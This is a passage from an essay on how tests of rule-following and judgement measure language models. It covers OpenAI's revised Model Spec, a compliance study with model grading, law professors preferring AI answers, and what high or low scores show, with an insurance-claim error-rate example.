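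The usual reply is that applying precise rules matters least, because ordinary software can already do it, and people want a language model for the cases that the rules don't settle. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, supports this reply to some extent, explaining that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version organises its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. A new section covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

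The new Model Spec text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases nobody anticipated. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's. For example, a model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it. No rule determines when such a warning is helpful or annoying.

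However, the revision relies partly on rules rather than judgement. Mowshowitz finds the firm prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority much the same. The model still has to work out which instructions apply and which takes priority, and game tests measure something close to that. The request for three haikus raises this kind of question, unlike the angry email.

Judgement is also a problem in tests of the Model Spec itself. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They say the Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but they found that the notes made the grades more accurate. Somebody therefore had to decide in advance what the Spec required in each case. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, and it may have scored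 highest partly because it agreed with its own answers.

The prompts described simple everyday situations and left out attempts to trick the model. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A high score on cases like these would be little better evidence of judgement than a high score on Magic.

Researchers can assess judgement without an answer key. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen contract law professors to choose between anonymous answers to 40 student questions. The professors preferred answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM to their peers' answers about 75% of the time. The advantage was about as large on questions that lacked a clear rule or depended on a vague standard.

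The professors' preference for AI answers weakens the assumption that models do well on clear rules and badly on vague ones. The professors agreed with each other more often than this shared preference would explain, which suggests they applied a common standard. But they judged which answer they would rather give a student, and a good short explanation of both sides is easier to write than a fair decision between two people who disagree about what happened.

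Game designers could use the same method by asking several experienced referees to compare models' rulings on situations that no rule covers, such as the swing on the chandelier. This would test judgement too, but without the answer key that made games attractive as tests.

### What a score supports

A low score can matter more than a high one. Suppose a model must apply the written terms, establish the facts and interpret a vague phrase such as "reasonable care" to handle an insurance claim correctly, and that its errors on these steps are independent. If it gets the facts right 85% of the time and the vague phrase right 80% of the time, it can handle at most 68% of claims correctly. It would handle about 67% correctly if it applied the terms correctly 98% of the time, but only about 41% if it did so 60% of the time.

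What a tester may conclude also depends on the kind of test.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High score on published rulings, without the rulebook | The model can answer common questions about this game | It can read and apply new rules |
| High score on new or edited rules, with the rulebook | It can apply explicit rules of similar length and difficulty to stated facts | It can resolve disputed facts, interpret vague terms or recognise when a rule defeats its own purpose |
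| Low score without the rulebook | It doesn't know this game well enough | It would do badly with a policy in front of it |
| Low score with the rulebook, after checks for trouble with pictures, tools and answer formats | It is likely to make mistakes with other long rulebooks full of exceptions | It can't apply a short, simple policy |

None of these scores measures whether a model will keep to a rule when someone argues with it, which the Call of Cthulhu experiment tested. A company also can't turn a score into an error rate for its own policy. If a model gets 95% of questions right under an edited Magic rulebook, that is a good reason to try it on insurance claims, but the company still has to measure its accuracy there. If the model gets 90 right out of 100 past claims whose outcomes experts agree on, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The sample should include some claims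 on which the experts disagreed at first, because a test without them would have the same gap as the games.
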